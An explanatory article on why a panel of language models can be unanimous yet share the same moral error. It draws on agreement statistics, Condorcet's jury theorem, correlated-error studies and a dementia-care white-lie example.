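# Unanimous Moral Verdicts from AI Models and the Errors They Can Share

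## What does it mean for a panel of AI models to agree on a moral verdict?

A panel of models is a group of language models that people ask the same question in order to compare their answers or combine them into one. (Language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and they learn to produce text from very large amounts of human writing.) Developers and researchers use panels to grade the output of other AI systems, label documents, check computer code and, in a growing body of research, answer moral questions. When the models give different answers, people usually take the disagreement as a sign that the case is uncertain. When every model gives the same answer, the verdict is unanimous, and people usually find that reassuring, although all the models may have made the same mistake.

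Staff on hospital wards sometimes face the question of whether to lie to a patient with dementia. In the northeast of England, one such patient kept calling for their "mam". A healthcare assistant replied that the patient's mother was at home and fine, knowing that this was untrue, and the patient seemed satisfied and did not ask again. Murray, Thompson and colleagues (2024) recorded this exchange in *An ethnographic study to develop a taxonomy of lies*, among 250 lies or untruths observed over 338 hours on two wards. The truth can cause great distress when the relative has died, and many care staff admit to lying even where their code of practice forbids it.

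Casey, Lynch and colleagues (2020), in *To Lie or Not to Lie*, held focus groups with 14 people with memory problems and 18 carers. All rejected deliberate lying meant to deceive, but they accepted a "good lie" or "white lie" in certain circumstances. *Fake bus stops for persons with dementia?* describes a similar divide in moral philosophy. Kant ruled out all lies, while a utilitarian judges a lie by its consequences and may find it justified. Suppose a researcher gives five models a case in which a patient whose mother died years ago asks where she is. The models must say whether the carer may answer that the mother is at home.

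### How a panel reaches a verdict

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested a panel of this size on 100 moral scenarios, using models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Every model received the same prompt, which described the case and required a yes-or-no judgment, a confidence rating from 1 to 5, a few sentences of reasoning and a label for the ethical framework behind the answer. Other studies use different labels. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), for example, allows only "acceptable" or "unacceptable", followed by a rationale. Fixed labels let researchers count the answers, which they could not do with free prose.

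Each model then answers separately. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which covers ten models, sent every question as a new request, with no memory of earlier ones. Because a model's answer can vary between runs, Madur put each question to each model three times and took the majority answer as its verdict. The last step is to combine the five verdicts by a vote or calculate how far apart they are. All five models gave the same verdict on 79 of the 100 scenarios.

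What agreement means depends on whether the models answer separately. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), models instead debate a dilemma over several rounds and may change their verdicts. If they end up unanimous, one of them may have given way.

Fixed labels can create disagreement between models or hide it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* also had models rate dilemmas on a scale from −1 to +1. These ratings shifted by only 0.10 to 0.21 across different forms of the question, whereas biases in the yes-or-no answers reached 0.9. Some splits between models therefore result from the format. The format can also hide a difference, because a model that finds the carer's lie barely tolerable and a model that finds it plainly right will both answer "permissible".

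### Where the method came from

Panels of model judges became a recognized method with *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024). At the time, researchers who wanted to grade AI output at scale mostly relied on one large model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4, which was expensive and tended to favor text from its own model family. Verga and colleagues replaced it with three smaller models from three different companies. Each model scored an answer on its own, and the scores were then pooled by majority vote if the answer was either correct or incorrect, or by averaging if the scores ran from 1 to 5. The panel matched human judgments better than GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the cost. They reasoned that models from different families have different quirks, which pooling dilutes.

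Query by committee, a much older machine learning technique, uses disagreement to choose which examples to label. Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky introduced it in 1992 for situations in which unlabeled examples are plentiful and labels are expensive. In the procedure described in *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2011), several committee members classify each example in a stream of unlabeled ones, and the learning program measures how much they disagree before deciding whether to request the true label. With two possible labels, disagreement peaks when the committee splits evenly between them (*Unsupervised Active Learning in Large Domains*, 2013).

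The purpose was to spend a labeling budget well. The program skipped examples on which the committee agreed because labeling them would probably add little information. This did not require assuming that the agreed answer was true. Later uses of the idea added that assumption.

Those uses have spread quickly since 2024. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) required more than 10,000 gradings of AI-written diagnoses, too many for a panel of doctors, so the researchers used a jury of three models and calibrated it against 300 expert scores. The mobile app OneAnswerAI queries models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together and, according to Foroudian's *OneAnswerAI compares AI models for answers*, accepts only information that the consensus supports. In ethics, *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang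 and colleagues, 2025) merged several models' scores on 42,501 everyday dilemmas into one collective judgment, then adjusted the models that differed most from it.

### Measuring agreement

For a single case, a common measure of spread is normalized vote entropy, which He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, define as

D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

Here n is the number of models, p is the share of them that chose a given label, and the sum runs over the labels chosen. D is 0 when all the models choose the same label and 1 when each chooses a different one. With five models, a 4–1 split gives 0.31 and a 3–2 split gives 0.42.

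The simplest statistic over a whole set of cases is pairwise agreement, the share of model pairs that give the same label. Five models form ten pairs. All ten agree on a unanimous case, six agree in a 4–1 split and four in a 3–2 split. Pairwise agreement can be misleading because two models that both answer "permissible" most of the time will often match by chance.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters, corrected for chance. Its formula is κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed share of matching answers and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two models judge ten cases. Both answer "permissible" on seven and "impermissible" on one, and they differ on the remaining two, once in each direction. They match on 80% of cases. But each model answers "permissible" eight times in ten, so chance alone would produce a match rate of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa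 is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If each model had used the two labels equally often, the same 80% would have given a kappa of 0.60. Verga and colleagues treat values above 0.6 as moderate and above 0.8 as strong, but note that opinions vary.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters and allows for missing answers. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the labels were pooled and reassigned at random. For the ten cases above, alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.337, or about 0.41. On both scales, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

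None of these formulas includes a term for the correct answer, so every number in the example would stay the same even if one of the seven shared "permissible" verdicts were a serious moral mistake.

### The disagreement signal and the four outcomes

Differences between models' answers can be used as a sign that a case is uncertain and needs review, and this disagreement signal does carry information. He and colleagues had six models label 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions, then asked experts to label cases on which the models disagreed strongly and give their reasons. Labeling instructions revised using the experts' labels and reasons produced 64.9% accuracy, compared with 57.8% for instructions that experts had refined over six months without the signal.

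Disagreement between models is informative on questions of value too. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models requests in which two values conflict and measured the standard deviation of their responses, a method they relate to query by committee. In the scenarios where five OpenAI models disagreed most, all five failed to follow OpenAI's published rules 9.7% of the time, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least, as judged by a majority of three models. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related result for single models. When a model's repeated moral verdicts on a scenario varied, changes to the text tended to flip them more easily, though the correlations were modest (0.23 to 0.49).

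The usual rule is to accept unanimous verdicts and send split cases to a person. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, state this rule for AI-written database queries. Their committees accept a query only if every member votes "correct", and human reviewers take the rest, because a wrong acceptance is worse than an unnecessary review. They also prefer unanimity because a simple majority can amplify a bias that several models share. Requiring unanimity protects against such a bias only if at least one member is free of it. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, says that such systems assume agreement indicates correctness, and calls this assumption unreliable.

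A panel can agree or split, and its majority can be right or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes. Researchers can count all four when they have an answer key. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and treated the most common answer among 100 people as correct. Kohli's reported rates for 1,000 items work out as follows.

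| | Majority right | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All nine models agree | 290 | 29 |
| The models split | 430 | 251 |

The 430 items in the lower left corner take up some of the reviewers' time but do no other harm, and such items are to be expected. Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, shows that even an ideal panel of competent, independent advisers will often be divided while its majority is right. With five such advisers, each correct 80% of the time, this happens in 61% of cases. The 251 items in the lower right corner are the errors that the signal is meant to catch, and a perfect reviewer of every split item would correct all of them. The 29 unanimous errors would remain, because the rule sends only split items to review. The rule is still sensible for a user of this panel, since 37% of the split verdicts were wrong and only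 9% of the unanimous ones.

All nine models were wrong on 51 items. On 22 of these they chose different wrong labels, so their disagreement showed that there was an error. When a question has only two possible answers, models that are all wrong must agree. Moral panels mostly use questions of this kind, and they have no answer key. Nobody can say which of the unanimous verdicts in Madur's 79 scenarios are right and which are wrong. How many are likely to be wrong depends on how often the models err on the same questions.

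### What "wrong" can mean

Suppose all five models answer that the carer in the dementia case may lie, but all five have overlooked something that makes the lie wrong, such as the patient's request, made while still well, never to be deceived. The panel then has a shared moral blind spot, which is a moral error that every member of a group makes, so that no disagreement within the group reveals it. Groups of people can have shared moral blind spots too.

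Calling the verdict an error assumes that moral verdicts can be wrong, and philosophers explain this in different ways. Realists hold that there is a fact about whether the lie wrongs the patient, whatever anyone believes, and five models can miss it just as five people can. Constructivists hold that moral truth depends on what people would endorse after full and informed reflection. On their view, the verdict is wrong if it would not survive that reflection, and five matching replies to a prompt are no substitute for it. By a more modest standard, the verdict is wrong if it conflicts with principles that the judges already accept, as it would if each model, asked separately, agreed that a patient's earlier wishes should decide such cases. All three views allow for unanimous error, because on none of them does the models' agreement make the verdict right.

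A unanimous panel can still be wrong unless consensus is itself the standard. Yuan and colleagues come close to treating it as the standard. They hold that social dilemmas rarely have objectively correct answers, put coherence ahead of correctness, and score each model by its distance from the collective judgment. These scores may help people who want a point of reference in an ambiguous situation, but they can't test the consensus, because a unanimous panel gets full marks whatever its verdict. Yuan and colleagues do propose one check on the consensus. They argue that if a model that strays from it can learn it after a small adjustment, this suggests that the consensus contains coherent moral knowledge, but a model can also learn a coherent mistake.

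## Why can disagreement not reveal an error that every model shares?

If all five models answer that the carer may falsely tell the patient that the mother is at home, the spread of their votes is zero. The spread would be zero whether the lie is permissible or seriously wrong, so we cannot tell which it is from the votes alone.

Besides voting, models can rate their confidence or predict how other models will answer. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, tested whether this extra information helps. They asked five open-source models questions of fact, common sense, expert knowledge and forecasting, collected 25 answers per question from each model, and combined the answers using five different rules. No rule was consistently more accurate than a single answer. The models' stated confidence was more closely related to how much agreement they expected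 than to whether they were correct. The researchers conclude that when errors are correlated, no rule that relies only on such internal signals can reliably separate unanimous right answers from unanimous wrong ones.

Trusting a unanimous verdict therefore requires an assumption about how the models err. People usually assume, often without saying so, that the models err independently.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

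The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the classic argument for trusting agreement in 1785. In it, a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and the voters err independently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that the probability of the majority being right then rises as the (odd) number of voters grows, and approaches 1.

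The votes behave like tosses of a coin biased toward the truth. With more votes, the share that are right tends to get closer to p, each voter's chance of being right, so it is less likely to fall below one half. If each voter is right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time with three voters, 94.2% with five and 98.0% with nine. Even if each voter is right only 51% of the time, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) calculate in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* that 100,000 voters would reach a correct majority with a probability of about 0.99999999987.

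Unanimity would be even stronger evidence. If five independent voters are each right 80% of the time, all five are wrong in only 0.032% of cases and all five are right in about 33%, so about one in a thousand unanimous verdicts would be wrong.

The theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer that doesn't depend on what the group decides. Moral questions can meet this condition even if moral realism is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a constructivist standard would be enough, provided that people constructed it before the vote.

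Independence is much harder to satisfy. Two voters err independently if learning that one is wrong does not change the probability that the other is wrong. Using a secret ballot or sending each model its question in a separate request stops one voter from influencing another, but these precautions do not guarantee independence, because a common cause can still shape several answers at once.

### Common causes

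Ladha (1992), in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes*, was among the first to work out how the theorem changes when votes are not independent. Jurors who share information cast correlated votes even if they never influence one another, and a majority keeps its advantage over a single juror only if the average correlation is low enough. Ladha saw free speech as one way to keep the correlation low.

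Dietrich and Spiekermann focus mainly on where the correlation comes from. They imagine a government that asks its economic advisers in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from talking to each other. The advisers all read the same reports, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and interpret them with the same theories. Most will wrongly predict growth. An outsider who learned that one adviser was wrong would have reason to suspect the reports, and so to expect the others to be wrong too. Overlapping training text and similar rules for acceptable answers could affect a panel of language models in the same way.

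Dietrich and Spiekermann restore independence by holding the common causes fixed. Once the advisers' reports and theories are fixed, any remaining differences between their answers come from causes private to each adviser. But the theorem then requires every adviser to be more often right than wrong under those conditions, and advisers with misleading reports are not. It is therefore hard to justify both assumptions at once, since independence is plausible only if one takes all the common causes into account and competence only if one ignores most of them.

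Suppose that half of all problems are straightforward, and each adviser is right on 99% of them, while the other half are slightly misleading, and each adviser is right on 49% of them. Each adviser is then right on 74% of all problems. The majority of a very large group is almost always right on the straightforward problems and almost always wrong on the misleading ones, so it is right on only 50% of all problems, and the government would do better to ask one adviser.

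Dietrich and Spiekermann replace Condorcet's theorem with one that assumes less about voters' competence. Voters may do worse than chance on some problems, as long as they are at least as likely to face a problem on which they beat chance by a given margin as one on which they fall below it by the same margin. Larger groups are still more accurate than smaller ones, but their accuracy levels off below 1. The limit is the share of problems on which each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the share on which each is equally likely to be right or wrong. If 20% of problems are misleading, a group of any size will be right at most 80% of the time.

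### A worked example

Invented figures can illustrate the effect on a panel of models. Suppose that 70% of the cases are easy, and every model gets them right. Another 28% are hard, and each model gets them right 80% of the time, independently of the others. On the remaining 2%, all the models are wrong because they share a moral blind spot.

A single model errs on all the blind-spot cases and a fifth of the hard ones, which makes 2% + 28% × 0.2 = 7.6% of cases. For a panel of five:

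- all five are right in 70% + 28% × 0.8⁵ = 79.2% of cases
- all five are wrong in 2% + 28% × 0.2⁵ = 2.01% of cases

The panel is unanimous in 81.2% of cases, and 2.01/81.2, or about 2.5%, of its unanimous verdicts are wrong. That is one in 40.

Suppose someone knows only that each model is right 92.4% of the time, and assumes that the five models err independently. They would calculate the probability that a unanimous verdict is wrong as 0.076⁵/(0.924⁵ + 0.076⁵), or about 1 in 266,000. The accuracy figure is exactly right, but the assumption of independence makes the result too low by a factor of about 6,600.

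The panel splits in 18.8% of cases, all of them hard. A simple majority vote has an overall error rate of 3.6%, and a reviewer who judged every split case correctly would lower it to 2.0%.

Adding more models would not remove the remaining errors. Each additional model makes it less likely that all of them are wrong on a hard case, but does not change the outcome of a blind-spot case. At least 2% of all cases therefore end in a wrong unanimous verdict, however many models of the same kind are added. This 2% is the error floor. Errors make up a slightly larger share of unanimous verdicts than of all cases. That share reaches a minimum of 2.4% with four models. It then rises toward 2.8%, because extra models break up some of the right unanimous verdicts on hard cases but none of the wrong ones on blind-spot cases.

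### Where the error floor comes from

Correlation between models does not always put a floor on the majority's error rate. According to a theorem in *Odds Law* (2026), as the number of voters grows, the probability of a wrong majority approaches the probability that the shared causes push each voter's accuracy below one half. In the example, this happens in 2% of cases. If the shared causes make some cases harder but never push accuracy below one half, the majority of a large enough group still finds the right answer, and correlation only increases the number of voters needed.

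A cleverer way of combining votes may not remove the floor. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove this for a model in which every pair of language models is equally correlated. Each language model has a hidden score, √ρ·U + √(1−ρ)·ξ, and errs when the score falls below a threshold. U is a random quantity common to all the models, ξ is a random quantity private to each, and ρ sets the weight of the common part. With very many models, the private parts average out and U remains. When U is low enough, most of the models err together, and the pattern of votes looks like one that a case with the opposite correct answer could produce. Even the best possible rule then chooses the wrong answer. For models with accuracy α, the error rate cannot fall below

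Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If α is 80% and ρ is 0.24, the floor is 4.3%. If ρ is 0.85, it is 18%, hardly better than a single model's 20%. These two values of ρ roughly span the range that *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reports for panels of models from different families.

The same limit exists in computing, where repeating a check takes little effort. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) consider a program that checks whether a number is prime, as some encryption systems must. Each round of the check wrongly passes a non-prime number at most a quarter of the time, so the probability that k rounds all pass it should be at most 4⁻ᵏ. But a stray error in the computer's memory can alter the program so that it accepts every number. They put the probability of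 this at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ over a month, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the risk that designers aim for. More rounds cannot reduce this probability, because the faulty program runs them all.

### When unanimity becomes suspicious

The result is very different without the easy cases. Suppose the models still share a blind spot on 2% of cases, and each is independently right 80% of the time on the other 98%.

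| Models | Unanimous verdicts, easy cases included | Share of these that are wrong | Unanimous verdicts, no easy cases | Share of these that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86.6% of cases | 2.6% | 53.0% of cases | 5.3% |
| 5 | 81.2% | 2.5% | 34.1% | 5.9% |
| 10 | 75.0% | 2.7% | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| 20 | 72.3% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 63.9% |

With five models, about 6% of unanimous verdicts are wrong. With twenty, 64% are wrong. Wrong unanimous verdicts make up about 2% of all cases either way, but correct ones become much rarer as models are added, because twenty models that each err independently a fifth of the time will all be right only about 1% of the time.

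*Too good to be true* describes the same reversal in police line-ups. Gunn and colleagues used an experiment in which witnesses picked out a guilty suspect 52% of the time, and estimated from it that they would pick an innocent suspect 13% of the time. They then assumed that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and that each witness at a biased line-up picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at first, the probability of guilt rises to about 94% after three unanimous identifications, then falls to about 59% after ten and eventually returns to 50%. This happens because ten witnesses at a fair line-up will all pick a guilty suspect only about once in 700 times, while ten at a biased one will all pick the suspect about a third of the time. Even if bias affects only one line-up in 10,000, ten unanimous identifications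 are weaker evidence than three.

Confidence in the suspect's guilt returns to 50% because a biased line-up provides no information about guilt. In the panel example, confidence keeps falling toward zero because a shared blind spot always produces the wrong answer.

Gunn and colleagues use their analysis to defend a rule in the Talmud. The Sanhedrin, a court that sat with 23 judges in ordinary capital cases, needed at least 13 votes to convict, but if all 23 voted to convict, the defendant went free. If 1% of trials are biased, the paper's figures imply that the probability of guilt is about 59% after a unanimous vote to convict and more than 99.9% after a vote of 13 to 10. These numbers are not literal estimates, because the error rates come from research on modern juries, the researchers chose the strength of the bias arbitrarily, and, as they acknowledge, judges who confer do not vote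 independently. The translation they quote also includes the Talmud's own reason for the rule, which is different. The court had to postpone the sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defense, and perhaps nobody on a unanimous court was likely to look for them.

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) models nine AI agents that each err 20% of the time, except in the 10% of cases where flawed shared evidence raises this rate. If the rate rises to 80%, the agents are wrong as often in those cases as they are right in the others. Unanimity is then equally likely with or without flawed evidence, so 10% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, the same as the share of cases with flawed evidence. Above 80%, unanimity becomes a sign of flawed evidence. At 90%, about 24% of unanimous verdicts are wrong,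 compared with 12% of all majority verdicts.

The reversal therefore depends on a shared failure producing unanimity more reliably than ordinary good judgment does. Gunn and colleagues assume this by giving every witness at a fair line-up the same large, independent chance of error, so their model has no suspects whom everyone would recognize. Adding easy cases greatly weakens the effect, because ordinary judgment then produces many unanimous verdicts too. In the table, the share of wrong verdicts barely changes when easy cases are present.

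Moral panels probably have many easy cases. Five independent models that were each 80% accurate would agree on only about a third of cases, whereas the five in Madur's study agreed on 79 of 100 (though shared errors would also raise that figure). Gunn and colleagues' argument doesn't show that unanimous verdicts are generally worse than split ones. It has more force for types of dilemma on which a panel nearly always splits. An unexpected unanimous verdict on one of these is a good reason to look for something in the wording or the background that pushed every model the same way.

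### The effective number of judges

Researchers often summarize the dependence between judges in a single figure, the effective number of independent judges:

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. The judges count as n if r is 0, but as only one if r is 1, because they then always err on the same cases.

The formula comes from the variance of the share of right votes, which measures how much that share fluctuates from case to case. For n judges with accuracy p and correlation r, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance as p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)r). For independent judges, the last factor is 1. The effective number is the number of independent judges that would produce the same variance as the actual panel. As n grows, the effective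 number approaches 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.1, a thousand judges are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

In the worked example with easy cases, any two models are both wrong in 2% + 28% × 0.2² = 3.12% of cases. If they erred independently, they would both be wrong in 0.076² = 0.58%. Dividing the difference by 0.076 × 0.924 gives the correlation between their errors, r = 0.36. The five models therefore have an effective number of 2.0, and no panel of such models, however large, could exceed 2.8.

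The effective number is useful when researchers average many judges' votes to compare two AI systems. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) used ten judges, whose effective number was about 3.5, to compare preferred and rejected answers on samples of 100 questions. The difference between the answers was statistically significant in 79% of samples when they treated all 1,000 votes as separate evidence, but in only 52% when they counted each question once.

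The effective number of judges does not measure how reliable a verdict is. Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote, and that 3.5 judges could not simply replace the ten. In the worked example, the five models have an effective number of 2.0 and are wrong in 2.5% of their unanimous verdicts, whereas two independent judges, each 92.4% accurate, would be wrong about 0.7% of the time when they agreed.

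Panels with the same effective number can have different error floors. In a second hypothetical panel, all the models are right in 81.5% of cases, and each errs independently 41% of the time in the remaining 18.5%. A single model still errs in 7.6% of cases, r is still 0.36, and five models still have an effective number of 2.0. But only 0.26% of this panel's unanimous verdicts are wrong, a tenth of the earlier figure, and the rate falls toward zero as the panel grows. Fewer are wrong because the models on this panel never do worse than chance, so it has no blind spots. An average correlation between pairs of models cannot distinguish the two panels.

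The effective number can also rise as the majority becomes less reliable. In another experiment, Hossain and colleagues left the judges' votes unchanged but reversed the reference answers on selected questions. They chose questions on which judges with a strong bias toward an answer's position had backed the answer that the reversal would make wrong. Once they had reversed 20% of the answers, the majority was clearly less reliable, yet the effective number, which is used to measure the panel's independence, had risen from 3.4 to 6.0.

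### Is dependent agreement still evidence?

Verdicts from models with a common background can still be useful evidence. In the worked example with easy cases, the odds that a single model's verdict is right are about 12 to 1. They rise to 28 to 1 when a second model agrees and to 38 to 1 when a third does. A fourth agreeing model raises them only to 40 to 1, and a fifth lowers them to 39 to 1.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, argues that when one person already holds a view, a second person's agreement adds support only if that person is more likely to agree when the view is true than when it is false. A disciple who believes whatever a guru teaches would agree either way, so a thousand such disciples add no support to the guru's word. In the worked example, the second model's agreement adds support because it agrees with the first in 95% of the cases where the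 first is right and only 41% of those where it is wrong. The fifth model's agreement adds none, because it agrees with the first four in 97% of the cases where they are all right and 98% of those where they are all wrong.

Lackey (2013), in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence*, objects that philosophers have been too quick to discount people who rely on the same source. Someone who accepts another person's word may first have considered that person's reliability, and may be ready to withdraw the belief given contrary evidence. Few people resemble the guru's disciples. The objection is sound as far as it goes, and it is compatible with Goldman's test, which a listener passes if they would have rejected a false report. Shared training text alone therefore does not make a panel's agreement worthless. The agreement's value also depends on whether the models would have departed from the text if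 it had been mistaken.

Kelly's *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) discusses disagreement between peers, people who are equally well informed and equally capable. It distinguishes the reasons that bear directly on a question from the evidence that other people's opinions provide. Both matter, and the agreement of enough independent people can outweigh one's own assessment of the reasons. But Kelly's earlier essay, *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), points out that the absence of dissent can be an accident. In Kelly's example, if a tyrant had killed everyone who would have disagreed, the survivors' unanimity would not make their view any better supported. Developers who all train their models to avoid the same unpopular answer could produce a similar unanimity, even if none of them intended to hide a moral truth.

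Each of these arguments depends on why the judges agree. Agreement supports a verdict when it is best explained by the reasons for that verdict. Suppose the five models accept the carer's lie because the truth would make the patient grieve afresh each time, and would change their answer if the truth did not have that effect. Their agreement is then evidence that this reason is strong. If they would have accepted the lie whatever the facts, perhaps because their training favors reassuring replies, their agreement adds no support beyond the reasons themselves.

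Models with a common origin may agree because they learned the same good reasons or because they share the same tendencies. Language models presumably condemn torturing a child for amusement because they learned from human writing that condemns it and gives excellent reasons. But models also agree when there is no reason to prefer any answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models strings of 32 random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. No choice could be correct, yet pairs of models matched more often than chance would predict, with correlations as high as 0.35. Shared knowledge cannot explain this result, which the researchers attribute to tendencies the models have in common.

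To find out which explanation applies, a researcher could give the panel two versions of the dementia case, one of which adds that the patient had asked, while still well, never to be deceived. If the models change their verdict, it depends at least partly on the patient's wishes. If they all give the same answer to both versions, they may have judged that the request does not outweigh the distress, or they may have ignored it, and their written reasoning might not show which. Whichever models are used, a researcher can vary only the considerations that someone has thought of, so a reason that both the models and the researcher overlook will be missing from every version of the case.

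## How often do language models make the same mistake when answers can be checked?

When questions have an answer key, researchers can count the errors models share instead of assuming a rate. Since 2025 they have done this for general knowledge, mathematics, science, law, forecasting and the history of writing. Some studies measure how often models get the same question wrong, and others measure how often two models that both answer a question wrongly give the same wrong answer.

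### Matching wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on a fixed set of questions. On Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford University, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. For every pair of models, the researchers took the questions that both got wrong and calculated how often the two chose the same wrong option. The average was 60%, compared with 33% if both had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. The average there was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

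Wrong answers matched more often when two models had a common origin. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a base architecture added 7.6 percentage points to the rate, and sharing a company added 6.6. More accurate models also matched more often. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy, while sharing a company added only 2.2 points.

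Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a similar trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. The correction is needed because accurate models agree mostly by being right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The measure is a version of Cohen's kappa that uses the probabilities models assign to each option. It compares the models' agreement with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

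The match rate can rise even as models share fewer mistakes in total. Suppose two models are each wrong on 30% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 7.5%. Better versions of them are each wrong on 10% and give the same wrong answer on 5.6%. Shared mistakes are now rarer, but they make up 56% of each model's errors, up from 25%. A user who relies on disagreement to find errors will therefore miss a larger share of them.

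Faulty answer keys could produce part of the trend. If the key is wrong, good models will all choose the correct option and all be marked wrong. As models make fewer real errors, these questions account for a larger share of their apparent errors.

### Errors that every model makes

Moral panels usually choose between two labels. In the study closest to them in format, *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026) asked four models from four companies ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 scripts, such as whether it runs from right to left. Each model answered between 74.5% and 81.5% of the 3,000 questions correctly. All four were wrong on 172 questions, or 5.7%. If models with these accuracies had erred independently, they would all have been wrong on only five or six questions. The least accurate model was right on about 2,235 questions, which is the most that all four could have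 answered correctly, so at least 7% of their unanimous answers were wrong.

Some of these errors may be mistakes in the answer key. Of the 172 unanimous errors, 75 are on whether people used a script for religion, and Fukui accepts that historically informed scholars could disagree about those answers. Without that question, 97 unanimous errors remain among 2,700 items, or 3.6%.

Unanimous errors were much rarer in a test of newer models on Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 four-option questions, without internet access. All 15 were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five. The correct option was "both" or "none" on two of the five, and the models tended to prefer a concrete answer. Another required a document that the prompt did not include, and a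 fourth was ambiguous. The fifth was about when criminal law begins to protect life, which legal scholars disagree on.

These five questions hardly amount to a shared blind spot, but the low number is less reassuring than it looks, because a large panel with weak members will often avoid a unanimous error by luck. Manrique and colleagues infer that the models collectively know the answers because at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Yet fifteen people guessing at random among four options would, on average, include at least one correct guess on 98.7% of questions, and a user couldn't tell which guess was correct. When models did fail, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

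### Can voting recover the right answer?

A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the Colombian questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. If models with the same individual accuracies had erred independently, as Condorcet's theorem assumes, a majority would have been right about 98% of the time. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so someone who didn't know which model was best would have gained by voting, but much less than if the errors had been independent.

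Denisov-Blanch and colleagues compared a simple majority vote with four rules that use more information. One takes the answer given with the most confidence, another weights votes by confidence, and a third weights each vote by how popular the voter predicts its answer will be. The fourth is the "surprisingly popular" rule, which Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed in 2017 to find the correct answer when only a minority of voters gives it.

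Under this rule, each voter gives an answer and also predicts how others will vote. The rule then selects the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted, even if most of them rejected it. The usual example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (The capital is Harrisburg.) Suppose 80% of voters wrongly answer yes and expect 95% of the votes to be yes. The other 20% know the right answer but also know that the mistake is common, and they predict 80%. The average prediction for yes is

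0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 80% = 92%

"Yes" gets 80% of the votes, less than the voters predicted. "No" gets 20%, more than the predicted 8%, so the rule correctly selects "no". The rule works because the informed minority expects to be outvoted, while the majority does not realize how many people disagree.

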